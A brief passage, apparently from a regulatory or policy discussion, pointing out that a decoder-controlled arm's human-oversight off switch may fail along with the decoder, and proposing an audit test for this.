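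User override is another gap. The off switch that a manufacturer describes to the FDA, or the control it provides for human oversight under the AI Act, could be one that the user operates through the decoder. The user would then lose that control whenever the decoder failed. An auditor can check for this by switching the decoder off and asking the user to stop the arm.
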